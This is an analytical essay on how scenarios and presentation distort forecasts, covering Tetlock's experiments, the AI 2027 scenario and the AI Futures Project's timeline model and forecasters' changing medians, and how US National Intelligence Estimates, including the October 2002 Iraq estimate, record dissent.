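Unpacking a description means replacing it with a list of the specific ways it could come true. This usually increases its support, because the list brings to mind possibilities that the general phrase didn't. If A₁ and A₂ are the two ways A could happen, the theory holds that:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Suppose someone has just read three stories, one in which AI progress slows, one in which it continues and one in which it takes off, and finds them equally convincing, so each has a support of, say, 5. When this reader compares the take-off story with "anything else", the alternative should have a support of 10 because it includes the other two stories. But "anything else" is vague and brings less to mind, so its support might be only 6. The reader then gives take-off a probability of 5/11, or 45%. If the reader judges the other two stories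 in the same way, the three probabilities add up to 136%.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring political experts' predictions, describes an experiment in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked experts to imagine various ways in which Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop. According to Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but the average total for Canada was 158% afterwards. The experts had also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, so thinking through more possibilities made them less accurate.

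Tetlock divides experts into "hedgehogs", who explain everything with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own views. Foxes usually forecast better, but in this exercise foxes who specialised in the topic did worst, because they took the strange possibilities seriously while hedgehogs dismissed them. LeCompte's review of Tetlock's book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that the scenarios affected experts more than non-specialists, and that the problem got worse as the scenarios became more detailed. When Tetlock pointed out the impossible totals, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the relative odds they had formed during the exercise.

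Scenarios about change also gained more probability than scenarios in which things stayed the same, so scaling the total back to 100% wouldn't fully correct the estimates. Suppose an expert starts with 60% on Canada staying together and 40% on various kinds of break-up, and these rise to 64% and 94%. Dividing both by 1.58 gives about 41% and 59%. The total is 100% again, but the expert has gone from expecting Canada to survive to expecting it to break up, without learning anything new about Canada.

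The evidence that scenarios reduce accuracy is weaker than the evidence that they inflate totals. Canada stayed together, but Quebec rejected sovereignty by only about one percentage point in 1995. If the vote had gone the other way, the experts who took break-up seriously would have looked wise. "No change" is also hard to define for AI, where rapid improvement has been normal for years. But a take-off would be a large change even by that standard, so readers of take-off scenarios should probably worry about the same bias.

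A little training might remedy this. Tetlock later helped lead a forecasting project that gave people less than an hour of training a year in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. The scenario group learned to explore assumptions and consider best and worst cases, but also to make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes the project's training as a rare success among attempts to train people out of their biases.

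### Whether several scenarios reduce overconfidence

Scenario planners have a reasonable answer to Tetlock. In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) argues that most people's forecasts are too narrow, so making many futures feel possible could bring their uncertainty closer to the right level. He ran two experiments on how scenarios affect people's confidence ranges and two on whether their beliefs are consistent. He concluded that scenarios probably help by using one bias, such as the conjunction fallacy, to counteract another, such as overconfidence.

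In Schoemaker's experiments, MBA students forecast business questions of their own choosing, such as a company's profit margin or market share, and gave a range around each forecast. Their ranges became wider after they used scenarios. But Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, point out that Schoemaker had no control group. Students might also have widened their ranges if they had just thought about their forecasts for longer. And a wider range is an improvement only if the original was too narrow. Someone who moves from "2028 to 2032" to "2027 to 2060" has become less confident, but not necessarily better calibrated.

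Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite in 1996, in an experiment that did have a control group. Psychology undergraduates forecast things like the murder rate in Chicago and the world's population over five decades. Those who read one or more scenarios became more confident in their forecasts than those who read none. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the two experiments were designed differently, or because the MBA students knew more about what they were forecasting.

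Phadnis and colleagues then tested scenarios on professionals who make long-range decisions, including company executives and government planners, in workshops for American transport agencies. These experts said whether the agency should make each of about fifteen investments, such as roads, railways and ports, and how confident they were. Each group spent the morning working through one scenario. In the afternoon, they watched videos of all the scenarios and heard how the other groups had judged the investments.

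After working through scenarios, experts changed their recommendation, their confidence or both in 55% of 343 judgments at a state transport department and 69% of 285 at an ocean port. Overall confidence hardly moved, however, going from 0.811 to 0.814 at the port. Experts who had worked through a single scenario became keener on investments that did well in it and less keen on those that did badly. After seeing several scenarios, they also came to prefer more flexible investments.

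These workshops had no control group either, so some of the changes may have come from a day of talking to other experts. Nobody estimated how likely each scenario was, so the results don't contradict Tetlock's. They do suggest that it matters which scenario someone reads. An official who reads only a fast take-off scenario may come to favour the policies that work best in one, without feeling any more confident than before.

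Wright and Goodwin suggest in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability* that several scenarios with different chains of causes may reduce overconfidence in any one of them. But scenarios that all rest on what the participants already believe can strengthen those beliefs. For example, the two endings of *AI 2027* might make a reader less sure whether humans will keep control, but no less sure about the take-off that both endings share.

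Reading two opposite scenarios can still skew people's forecasts. In an experiment on product demand, everyone saw past sales, and some people also received a best-case and a worst-case scenario. Those with the scenarios made less accurate forecasts and worse production decisions. They focused on whichever scenario fitted the latest sales figure and discounted the other. Someone who reads a fast and a slow AI scenario the week after an impressive new model comes out could easily make the same mistake.

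### A ten-step story

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, even though each step is likely. For the story to be more likely than not, each step would need a probability above about 93%.

The probability of each step in a scenario has to be estimated given that all the earlier ones have happened. AI doing most of the coding at a company by 2028 may look unlikely today, but much less so if it already does half of the coding in 2027. When the steps make each other more likely, a critic who multiplies together the probabilities they have today will usually get an answer that is far too low.

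A scenario with an 11% chance of happening as written can still be the most likely one. Suppose it has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of going as written and a 20% chance of going some other way, regardless of what happened before. Each path with exactly one departure then has a chance of about 2.7%, and paths with more departures are even less likely. So an author can honestly call a scenario their best guess while believing that it very probably won't happen as written.

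Nor does the 11% tell us how likely the general outcome is. If the story ends in superintelligence by 2035, say, then the chance of superintelligence by 2035 is the chance of the story plus the chance of getting there in some other way. That depends on what happens when the story goes wrong:

| Chance of the outcome if the story fails at some step | Overall chance of the outcome |
|---|---|
| 0% | 11% |
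| 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 80% | 82% |

Many steps in a scenario aren't necessary for take-off. A scenario might say which company leads, when a spy steals its model and how the president reacts, but take-off needs only a few technical developments. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones. If four of them are enough for take-off and the other six make no difference to those four, the chance of take-off is at least 0.8⁴, or 41%.

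Tversky and Kahneman noticed a related problem. People tend to overestimate the chance that a plan will succeed when it depends on a series of likely steps, and to underestimate the chance of failure when it could happen in many ways that each seem unlikely. A slower AI future can likewise come about in many ways. Chips could run short, investors could lose patience, or research could get harder faster than AI gets better at it. None of these makes as good a story as an intelligence explosion, but a forecaster has to estimate the chance that at least one of them happens.

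### Plausible steps in *AI 2027*

One criticism of *AI 2027* is that each step is plausible but the whole scenario is not. It runs for years and specifies companies, dates, levels of AI ability and political decisions, so the chance that everything in it happens is tiny. Readers who find each step believable may not notice this. LeCompte draws a similar lesson from Tetlock's book, that experts who build detailed scenarios will probably convince the most people, whether or not they are right.

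Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that a detailed scenario is unlikely to happen exactly as written. They wrote that they had tried to be as concrete as possible "even though this means depicting one of many possible futures", and compared the task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. They argue that writing out a full scenario made them notice questions they had missed, and sometimes realise that a possibility was more or less likely than they had thought. A written scenario also lets people check years later who was right.

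The best defense of detailed scenarios is that they make critics say which step they reject. "AI will transform the world soon" is hard to argue with because it could mean almost anything. Someone who rejects the take-off in *AI 2027* has to argue that AI won't learn to code well enough, that coding won't speed up research enough, or that something else will get in the way. Different evidence would settle each of these objections. Saying that the whole story is improbable doesn't identify any of them, and would apply equally to a detailed story in which little happens.

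Tversky and Kahneman's work offers some support for this defence. They pointed out that a forecast must be informative as well as likely to be true, so "inflation will be between 6% and 9%" may be more useful than "between 3% and 12%", even though it is more likely to be wrong. They also thought scenarios were good for stimulating the imagination and showing that something could happen, but could be highly misleading as the main way to judge probabilities.

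AI 2027 also mentions a scenario that one of its authors wrote in August 2021. It says the earlier scenario got many things wrong but correctly predicted chain-of-thought reasoning (AI working through problems in steps), American controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs, all more than a year before ChatGPT. This is decent evidence that a detailed scenario can be worth reading even when it fails as a whole. The evidence would be stronger with a full count of hits and misses, since any sufficiently detailed story will get something right.

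The plausible-steps criticism is a good objection to treating *AI 2027* as a step-by-step forecast, but it doesn't show that a take-off in the next decade is unlikely. The reply mostly concerns critics, who look for the weakest step. It does little for ordinary readers, who may just come away more worried. They would do better to write down a probability for take-off before reading, then spend a few minutes afterwards imagining in similar detail how it might not happen.

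AI forecasts are sensitive to presentation even when no scenario accompanies the question. Sarma and colleagues report that framing a question differently can shift experts' AI timelines by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition of the milestone stays the same.

### Disagreement and trust

Publishers also have to decide how to show that experts disagree. Two forecasters could both say a milestone will arrive between 2030 and 2035, or one could say 2030 and the other 2035. A reader learns roughly the same thing about the likely dates either way, but may trust the forecasters more in one case than in the other.

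A range hides disagreement among forecasters just as an average does. "2030 to 2035" can mean that everyone is unsure, or that half the group is confident in 2030 and the other half in 2035. A group could still be tempted to publish one range and keep its arguments private, because open disagreement may look like ignorance. Visible doubt may also bring the group less attention, since LeCompte reports that the media tend to prefer decisive forecasters ("hedgehogs") to those who hedge more ("foxes").

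Trust is also a poor measure of whether readers are well informed. According to LeCompte, Tetlock found that forecasters who appear more in the media tend to be more overconfident, and that the public judges forecasts by cues such as fame, institutional affiliation and how detailed a scenario is, all of which may go with lower accuracy. Readers could therefore trust a more confident group over one that shows its disagreements, even if the confident group's forecasts are worse.

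## Publishing each forecaster's own estimate side by side

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project publish separate forecasts under their own names, so readers can see where they disagree. They share one computer model, but each chooses their own inputs and adjusts the results by judgment. In the August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that an Automated Coder (AC) would arrive by November 2027. Brendan Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, put the 50% date at January 2029, and Lifland put it at January 2030.

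### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project released the model in December 2025. It simulates software research at a leading AI company, starting from projections of the company's computing power and human workforce. It measures AI ability in "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by software efficiency. If researchers can get the same performance from half the computing power, effective compute doubles.

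The authors then have to decide how much effective compute an AC needs. At first they relied on METR's measurements of time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Each author guesses what horizon an AI would need, at an 80% success rate, to replace all of a company's programmers. The model then calculates when AI will reach that horizon.

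If AI had no effect on research, this would mostly be a matter of extending a line on a graph. But AI can help with the research that improves it, so the model includes a feedback loop:

1. Better AI does more of the company's coding, so researchers can set up experiments faster.
2. The experiments also need computing power. A company with ten times as much coding labour but the same chips gets much less than ten times the research.
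3. Research makes the software more efficient, which increases effective compute. Each improvement takes more work than the last.
4. The extra effective compute makes AI better at coding and at research taste, and the loop starts again.

Faster coding helps less and less once chips are the bottleneck. After AC, the speed of take-off therefore depends mainly on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find.

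The ratio *b* captures this contest. It is the time AI takes to double the speed of research, divided by the time the previous doubling took. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If *b* is 0.7, as in the older model behind *AI 2027*, ten doublings take 3.2 years, and infinitely many would take only 1/(1 − 0.7), or 3.3 years. If *b* is 1.2, ten doublings take 26 years. With Lifland's median settings in December 2025, *b* was 1.2 when only research taste was improving. But he was very unsure of those settings, and *b* fell below 1 in 38% of his simulations. Take-offs are faster than this in the full model, because the company also keeps buying chips.

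The model runs many times, drawing each uncertain number from a range the author chose. This produces a probability distribution over dates for each milestone from AC to superintelligence. A single run with every number set to its median can give a noticeably different date from the median of all the runs, so two charts from the same author can seem to conflict.

Only some of the inputs are based on data, and the authors call the others "intuitive guesses". METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that the model's conclusions hold up fairly well without most of its complexity. The simpler version still has two big uncertainties: how to measure progress in algorithms, and how much effective compute AI needs to automate a given share of real tasks.

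### The numbers they set differently

In April 2026, Kokotajlo thought the time horizon was doubling every 4 months and Lifland thought every 4.5. By August, they also differed on how fast research taste improves as effective compute grows, with Kokotajlo setting the rate at 3, Lifland at 2.3 and a third forecaster, Halstead, at 2.69. The three were much closer on how far the best human researchers surpass the median one at choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland both estimated 4 times, and Halstead estimated 4.35.

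The August update added two other ways to estimate when AC will arrive. One uses revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points AI has gained on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The update's preferred method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. This method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of one means no help.

Kokotajlo, for example, put current uplift at 2 and uplift at AC at 20, with uplift minus one doubling every 5 months. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts AC in May 2028. The full model gives him an earlier date because it lets the doubling time shrink as AI takes over more of the coding.

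These inputs are shaky too. In surveys of Anthropic staff, estimated uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the earlier figure was a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the later one was a geometric mean. Kokotajlo suspects that the staff overestimate their uplift, but he reasons that this wouldn't distort the growth rate much unless the bias had been getting worse.

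### From the model's output to a forecast

Each author's final, "all-things-considered" forecast also accounts for factors outside the model, including the chance that the model is wrong. In December 2025, Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for AC, which he moved to mid-2032 because he was worried about training data shortages and undiscovered mistakes. He had made a similar adjustment to the older model's forecast, from December 2028 to 2030, and was glad he had.

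But he adjusted take-off to be faster. The model gave a 43% chance of going from AC to superintelligence in under three years, and he raised it to 60% because the model leaves out AI's contributions to chip design, chip production and the wider economy. By January 2026, these adjustments put his AC median about a year and a half later than the model's and his TED-AI median about a year and a half earlier.

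In December, Kokotajlo kept the model's median for AC, even though he felt intuitively that AC couldn't be more than five years away. He thought his intuition was probably wrong. But he widened the distribution in both directions, leaving a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050.

In August 2026 Halstead thought his results looked too confident, so he lowered his estimated chance of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

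### How the medians moved

The AI Futures Project has reconstructed its forecasters' medians for AGI, by which it means TED-AI, from old posts and surveys. Kokotajlo's was around 2070 in 2018, and Lifland's was 2060 in 2021. They have moved as follows since *AI 2027* came out:

| Date | Kokotajlo | His stated reason | Lifland | His stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic's argument from benchmarks, which moved him from 2027 in February | 2031 | Two models gave 2027 and 2028 for superhuman coding, and he allowed for errors in them |
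| July 2025 | – | – | 2033 | Corrections to those models, and signs that AI tools can slow programmers down |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | A conversation with the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | Progress was slower than in *AI 2027* | 2035 | Early results from the new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | The new model, which he trusted more than his intuitions | January 2035 | The new model, adjusted for a faster take-off |
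| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Faster growth in time horizons, and an impressive new Claude model | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons |

The forecasts for AC, a milestone the project introduced with the new model, have moved steadily earlier:

| Forecaster | January 2026 median | April 2026 median | August 2026 median | 10% chance by (August) | 90% chance by (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
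| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | – | – | January 2029 | January 2027 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 | October 2070 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons for the April move. METR had released a new version of its measurements with a faster trend, and new models had kept up the pace. Both forecasters had previously used a doubling time of 5.5 months. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo, so he cut his estimate of the time horizon an AC would need from three years to one.

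The August move was smaller. Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date. He also judged that events were moving at about 75% of the speed in *AI 2027*, which would put AC in mid-2027. The forecasters had just agreed to assume the fastest feasible progress, so part of the change could come from that assumption rather than from a change in their views.

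The August figures also show where the forecasters disagree most, which the medians alone would not. Their 10% dates fall within five months of each other, while Lifland's 90% date is forty years after Kokotajlo's. They nearly agree on how soon AC could come, but disagree much more about how long it might take if current trends fail.

### The attack on the original model

The models published with *AI 2027* drew heavy criticism, most thoroughly in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025). titotal devotes much of the critique to attacking the assumption that time horizons grow "superexponentially", according to a response titled *The practical value of flawed models*.

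Each doubling of the time horizon takes the same time on an exponential trend, but less time than the last on a superexponential one. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less. An infinite number of doublings then fits into 6/0.1 = 60 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in five years whether it starts at one minute or one hour. A modeller needs a good reason to choose a superexponential curve, because that choice largely commits them to an early date.

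The AI Futures Project argues that the trend in AI time horizons must eventually bend upwards, because AI will at some point outperform humans on tasks of any length and its time horizon will then be infinite. That is a fair argument that the trend will bend, but it doesn't show that the bend has started or how sharp it will be.

The team conceded several smaller points. It agreed that a graph it had promoted didn't represent the model's typical path, and it dropped one of its arguments for superexponential growth. It accepted that it might be better to leave out a benchmark whose maximum score it had guessed, though it still thought a guess was better than no estimate. Lifland had already released a revised model in June 2025, which titotal thought addressed some of the objections but not most.

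*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the dispute to how closely a model's calculations and graphs should match past data, and judges titotal too strict in several places. There is something to this, since a forecasting model can be useful without fitting every old data point. But the project's own later work suggests that titotal was right to distrust the dates. When the AI Futures Project ran the old and new models with Lifland's median settings, the date for a superhuman coder (a somewhat stronger milestone than AC) moved from January 2027 to December 2031. It breaks down the five years roughly like this:

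- Two years came from AI giving less help to research before coding is fully automated. The old model had ignored diminishing returns, and it also had a bug.
- One year came from slower expected growth in computing power and staff.
- One year came from counting the computing power that experiments need.
- One year came from new estimates of the inputs, mostly about the time horizon trend.

The new model keeps the superexponential curve, though users can switch it off. Switching it off delayed AC by five years in Kokotajlo's December 2025 forecast, to 2034, or only to 2030 if he also assumed the faster doubling time of recent models. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project listed disagreement about the curve among the "huge weaknesses" of relying on time horizons. This was one reason it gave the most weight to coding uplift, where the shape of the curve matters less. This is a better answer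 to titotal than the argument about infinite horizons.

### One title for several forecasts

The name *AI 2027* could include only one date. A footnote mentioned that Kokotajlo's median had moved later, and the team had considered setting the story a year later. Kokotajlo later explained that changing the date would have taken a lot of work and wouldn't have affected the scenario's implications.

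When Kokotajlo said in November 2025 that his timeline was now around 2030, the AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, treated this as a failed prediction and reported that a White House adviser was angry too. Marcus concluded that AGI would not arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Kokotajlo's forecast didn't support so definite a conclusion, because a median of 2030 leaves plenty of probability for earlier years.

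On 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario's foreword saying that they don't know exactly when AGI will arrive, that 2027 was their most likely year, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". This note should have been there from the start. People who have only heard the title or seen it in a headline won't see the note.

The model's website had a similar problem, because it can include everyone's forecasts but has to show one person's by default. After the newspapers' mix-up over Lifland's settings, the AI Futures Project made Kokotajlo's the default. A chart showing every author's forecast, like the one in the August update, is a better solution.

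### Tracing a disagreement

Publishing the settings as well as the results lets readers work out why two forecasters disagree. Suppose AI's 80% time horizon is now one hour. Reaching a working year of about 2,000 hours takes 11 doublings, which is 44 months at Kokotajlo's doubling time of 4 months and just under 50 at Lifland's 4.5. So on a simple exponential trend, their different doubling times shift the forecast by only about half a year. Kokotajlo's decision to require a horizon of one year instead of three shifts it by about the same amount, since tripling the horizon takes 1.6 doublings.

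The published adjustments show one large source of the remaining disagreement. In January 2026, Lifland's and Kokotajlo's AC medians were a little over two years apart. Lifland had added about a year and a half to his model's output, while Kokotajlo had added nothing to his a few weeks earlier. So more than half of the gap seems to have come from how much each trusted the model, which better data on time horizons wouldn't necessarily settle.

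The format also lets readers see changes of mind, as well as oddities that a vague statement such as "AGI is a few years away" would hide. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's August post asked why Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI, an AI that matches the top experts at virtually everything, was November 2028 when his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher was a month later. TED-AI should be good at AI research too, so one would expect the Superhuman AI Researcher to come first.

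Some of the reasoning behind the estimates stays private. In December 2025 Kokotajlo said he had information he couldn't share that pushed him towards shorter timelines. *AI 2027* has five named authors, but the published record of medians covers only Kokotajlo and Lifland.

### Shared data and shared colleagues

Another reader of the August post found it odd that the authors published different forecasts, and asked why anyone else should change their mind if the authors couldn't persuade each other. Someone replied that it was interesting in itself that three people with similar information reached such different answers. The reply is right that the differences are worth seeing, but readers could easily treat the points the three agree on as if three separate investigations had confirmed them.

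The forecasters use the same model, so they can share its mistakes. The old model neglected diminishing returns, which would have made the dates too early whoever chose the settings. The forecasters also react to the same news. Between January and August 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AC medians each moved about two years earlier, and the gap between them hardly changed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all came to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 after METR's report on Anthropic in November.

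If Naam is right that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in messy real work, time horizons will mislead all three forecasters in the same direction. Adding coding uplift and revenue reduces this risk, but agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it looks because the same person picks the settings for each. The authors admit that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed what they already believed, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he chose his uplift settings.

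They also influence each other directly. Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time for uplift would have been shorter than 5 months if he hadn't partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt. Deferring may well have improved his forecast, but it also means that his estimate partly reflects Lifland's. Anyone combining the three forecasts should count them as fewer than three independent opinions, and how many fewer depends on how strongly their errors are correlated.

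The three also don't represent informed opinion as a whole, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to take a job forecasting it. Lifland used to correct for this. In 2021, when his median was 2060, he assumed that people in AI safety were biased or selected towards short timelines. By mid-2024 his median had moved to 2035, and he thinks this was at least partly because he had spent a lot of time with them.

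## How intelligence estimates record dissent

The AI Futures Project publishes several forecasts and leaves readers to combine them. American intelligence agencies instead issue one joint judgment in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) and attach any objections to it. They have done this since 1950, so there is plenty of evidence about what happens to recorded dissents.

### From a request to an approved text

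A senior official, a military commander or the chair of a congressional committee can ask for an NIE. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts under the Director of National Intelligence, then writes the terms of reference, which set out the questions, the drafters and the timetable. The remaining steps, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, go roughly like this:

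1. A lead drafter writes the text and the council reviews it.
2. Experts in the agencies comment on the draft. Their representatives then meet and go through it together, a stage known as coordination.
3. The CIA's clandestine service checks the human sources and removes unreliable ones.
4. The heads of the agencies meet, with the Director in the chair, to approve the final text. It then goes to the president, senior policymakers and Congress.

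Most disagreements come up during coordination and are usually resolved there. An objector can get the wording changed, give in, or warn the others that the head of the objecting agency will probably dissent at the final meeting.

The National Security Act requires NIEs to include alternate views "whenever the Council considers appropriate", so the council decides whether to include them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*. A 1946 directive, written before the CIA existed, was stricter and required every joint report to note any substantial dissent by a participating agency.

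### Kent's rules for footnotes

Sherman Kent, a historian from Yale, chaired the board that produced the estimates from 1952 to 1967. His *The Law and Custom of the National Intelligence Estimate* (1976) describes the rules that developed around dissent. The most important was that the estimate belonged to the Director of Central Intelligence, who then led both the CIA and the wider group of agencies. The other intelligence chiefs could argue with him and dissent from his text, but they couldn't outvote him, and he couldn't make them agree. Walter Bedell Smith, the director who introduced NIEs, said he would be willing to publish one even if every other chief dissented. The main text of an NIE is usually the majority view, but these rules make it slightly misleading to call it that.

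Since the estimate was the director's own, he couldn't dissent from it. This caused trouble in 1956, when the agencies considered how Arab countries would react if the United States sent arms to Israel. The drafters and the other chiefs expected very strong opposition to any shipment. Allen Dulles, the director, thought there was an even chance of avoiding the worst consequences if the arms were moderate in amount and mostly defensive. He put the majority's view in one paragraph and his own in the next, and labelled both, though he could have printed his own view and left everyone else to dissent in footnotes. Nobody found out who was right, because the United States didn't send the arms. Any conditional forecast can go untested in this way if its condition isn't met, including a forecast of what AI companies would do under a treaty that nobody signs.

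By custom, dissenters could write almost anything in a footnote, at almost any length; one director said they could even include the Lord's Prayer. But a dissenter who wrote several hundred words had to put a shorter version beside the conclusions at the front and refer readers to the rest. The director also discouraged dissenters from pointing out that they had been right last time or questioning the other side's sanity or morals. When one dissenter wrote such a footnote, Dulles told him that he would have to add his own footnote to it, and that the two of them could go on like this indefinitely.

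The rules required a dissent to identify the dissenter, but for years the estimates gave only a job title. They began to include names after Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, looked at an Air Force objection in 1965 and asked who the dissenter was.

Kent thought footnotes preserved different readings of the evidence and gave dissenters less reason to take their case to the president privately. He tells of an Air Force officer who interrupted a briefing to tell President Eisenhower that he disagreed with a finding about Soviet forces. Eisenhower asked whether the officer's view was in a footnote. It wasn't, and Dulles hadn't heard it before, so Eisenhower had Dulles withdraw the estimate and take it back to the agencies. Nobody else there supported the Air Force, and its view went into a footnote.

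Kent couldn't say how often the dissenters were right. His office spent almost three years checking about a hundred old estimates against events. This worked for things people could count or date, such as economic growth or the arrival of a new weapon. For most other questions, he could compare an old estimate only with a newer one.

### Why analysts dissent less than they disagree

Robert Carlin spent thirteen years as a division chief in the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR), the agency best known for dissenting. In *Spooks and the Art of the Dissenting Footnote*, Carlin writes that analysts rarely agree on anything, so one would expect many more dissenting footnotes than there are. He blames their superiors, who don't like to be seen disagreeing with something as prestigious as an intelligence assessment. Colleagues also consider footnotes bad manners, so some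 agencies keep quiet and hope that INR will object for them.

This makes it hard to learn much from the number of dissenters. A footnote from INR might reflect its view alone or the view of several agencies that let INR take the blame for dissenting. Readers may also discount INR's dissents because it objects so often.

Carlin thinks a good footnote should take the form "No, Y because…", but lack of space often reduces it to "No, not X". Readers then learn that somebody doubts the main judgment but get no alternative to it. He also hints that drafters sometimes change the main text late so that a footnote no longer makes sense and has to be removed, even though the dispute continues.

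Derek Grossman, a former briefer for the Defense Intelligence Agency, describes similar pressure inside the agencies in *Giving Intelligence Analysts Their Voices Back* (2016). He says analysts often have to fight their own managers to include a dissent, and most give up. He proposes letting analysts send policymakers articles that nobody else has reviewed or coordinated. To prevent abuse, he would require analysts to sign these articles and might limit how many they can write each year.

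One objection is that officials would pick whichever article suited them, though Grossman reasonably replies that they already do. But if only determined or ambitious analysts write such articles, officials will also get an unrepresentative sample of what the agencies' staff believe. Asking every analyst for an estimate, as the AI Futures Project does with its small group of forecasters, would avoid this bias.

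### The Iraq estimate of October 2002

In September 2002, while President Bush was seeking authority for a war, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Iraq's weapons. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's later report, the intelligence agencies had never written an NIE on the subject, and their last thorough joint assessment dated from December 2000. They finished the NIE in a few weeks, and Congress received it on 1 October.

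The National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) began with the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. Most agencies thought Iraq had started rebuilding its nuclear programme around the end of 1998. According to the estimate, Iraq probably couldn't make a bomb until 2007 to 2009 unless it got weapons-grade material from abroad, in which case it would need a year at most.

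Much of the nuclear case rested on high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies believed Iraq wanted them as rotors for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. They considered Iraq's attempts to buy the tubes, magnets and machine tools "compelling evidence" of a revived programme.

Three agencies recorded objections in the key judgments:

| Agency | What it disputed | What it still accepted | Where the objection appeared |
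|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | The tubes probably weren't for the nuclear programme | Iraq was rebuilding the programme | One sentence in brackets, after the claim about the tubes |
| INR | There was no compelling case that Iraq had a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme, and the tubes were probably for artillery rockets | Iraq wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to keep and acquire related capabilities | A pointer in the first paragraph and two paragraphs near the end |
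| Air Force intelligence | Iraq wasn't developing its drones mainly to deliver chemical or biological weapons | The drones could be used in that way | One bullet point among the others on missiles and drones |

INR's dissent was better than most of those Carlin describes, at least on the tubes. INR offered another explanation for them and gave its reasons: Iraq wanted a very large number of tubes, had tested them in ways that didn't suit centrifuges, and had made unusually little effort to hide the purchases. INR also relied on the Energy Department's technical experts, who thought the tubes were poorly suited to enriching uranium.

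INR, however, would not set a timetable for a programme it couldn't see, so it said it was unable to predict when Iraq might get a weapon. This was reasonable, but it left readers with no other date to compare with the forecast of 2007 to 2009. Someone who doubts that AI will take off faces the same problem when debating forecasters who publish medians.

Counting agencies by their conclusions can be misleading. The Energy Department's experts rejected the most important evidence for the nuclear programme, but the department still agreed that the programme existed. A reader who saw only the conclusions would have counted it with the majority.

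Another INR objection was much harder to find. Page 24 of the estimate relayed a foreign report that Niger had planned to send uranium to Iraq. INR's judgment that the claims about African uranium were "highly dubious" appeared on page 84, in an annex about aluminium tubes.

### Who read the dissents

Members of Congress had to visit a secure room in the Capitol to read the estimate, according to PolitiFact's *When a briefing isn't as good as a book*. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read past the five-page summary. The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report* says that when a newspaper later asked senators, 22 said they had read the whole document before they voted. A former committee aide was certain the true number was below ten, but the committee says there is no record.

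INR's main dissent was in the summary, so even a senator who stopped after five pages could have seen it. Senators who read further still disagreed. Patrick Leahy found enough in the estimate to vote against the war, while Pat Roberts concluded from it that Iraq had the weapons. Many other senators relied on briefings from officials.

The public saw less of the disagreement. On 4 October the CIA's director released an unclassified white paper, which the Senate Intelligence Committee's *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* compares with the classified version. The key judgments were almost identical, but the classified text began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its programmes and directed readers to INR's alternative view. The public text simply stated that Iraq had continued them and omitted the reference to INR's view. It did mention that some specialists thought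 the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not which agencies they worked for.

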